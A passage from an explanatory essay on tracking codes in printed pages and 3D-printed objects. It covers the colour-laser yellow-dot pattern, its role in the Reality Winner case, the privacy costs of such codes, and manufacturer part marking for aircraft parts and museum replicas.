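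Even a perfect code gives only the printer's number. Investigators can trace a gun's number to a buyer because the law requires dealers to keep records, but no such law covers printer shops. To trace a printer, they would have to ask the manufacturer, the online marketplace or the company running the owner's account. Printers also change hands, and if they do so as often as guns, the first buyer will frequently be the wrong person.

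### The yellow dots on office printing

The closest working precedent is the pattern of yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page. The dots are about a tenth of a millimetre wide and almost invisible without blue light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the version used by one line of Xerox printers, a grid of 15 columns by 8 rows repeated across the page. The grid encodes the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Manufacturers had introduced the dots years earlier to help governments pursue people who counterfeited banknotes, and most customers did not know about them.

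The dots' effect on crime is hard to assess, as is that of copiers that refuse banknotes. Press reports in 2004 described Dutch police using the dots against a counterfeiting gang, but nobody appears to have published a count of cases in which the dots led to a suspect.

The best-known case shows how little the dots may add. In 2017 *The Intercept*, a news site, published a scan of a secret report on Russian hacking, and outside researchers read the printing time and the printer's serial number from the dots. The government soon charged Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency. According to the FBI's affidavit, investigators had found her through the agency's own records, which showed that six people had printed the report and that she had emailed the news site from her work computer. As with toolmarks, the identification relied heavily on a short list of candidates.

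Tracking codes reduce the privacy of everyone who prints. A code meant to catch counterfeiters also appears on pages from whistleblowers, journalists' sources and political campaigners, and anyone who obtains a page can try to read it. Marks in 3D-printed objects could reveal more. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mark could carry a user's identity or the place of printing, so even ordinary household objects would record where someone was.

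A short code containing only the printer's number would protect privacy better than a longer one and fit on smaller objects. A law could also restrict use of the sales records by requiring a court order before a manufacturer links that number to a customer. The printer's owner would still have to trust that nobody had built a separate list linking printers to customers.

### When the maker wants the mark

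Marking is much easier in industry because the manufacturer benefits from it. An aircraft parts company can put a number in every part, record it at the factory and tell buyers to reject any part without one. A missing mark is then a warning, whereas printed guns normally have no mark. The manufacturer also controls the printers and holds the records, so nobody has to restrict customers' printers or build a new register of owners.

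The marks can be read without specialised equipment. *Ubiquitous Metadata* (2024) describes G-ID, a method that changes slicing settings that do not affect an object's shape, so that each copy has a slightly different surface texture. A phone app can then use one photograph to tell apart copies that look the same to a person.

A counterfeiter can copy one number onto a thousand parts, so the buyer has to ask the manufacturer whether the number exists, what part it belongs to and whether someone else has already registered it. The same kind of check exposed AOG Technics' forged certificates, and here it would add the missing link between the certificate and the object. It would not show that the part is sound. It would also not reveal that a genuine part sold as new had been used for years, unless airlines recorded each use under the same number.

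Accidental marks suit industry too, because a buyer knows which machines a supplier is supposed to use. If a supplier has promised to print a part on one of five approved machines, a classifier only has to decide whether the part matches any of them. King's team had this sort of check in mind. A wrong answer would usually lead to a phone call and a second test, not a criminal charge.

A museum that sells printed replicas of artifacts can mark them at almost no cost, and an expert who finds the mark will know that a piece offered as ancient is a replica. A forger who prints a copy will not add a mark, so marking protects buyers only when someone sells a marked replica as an original.
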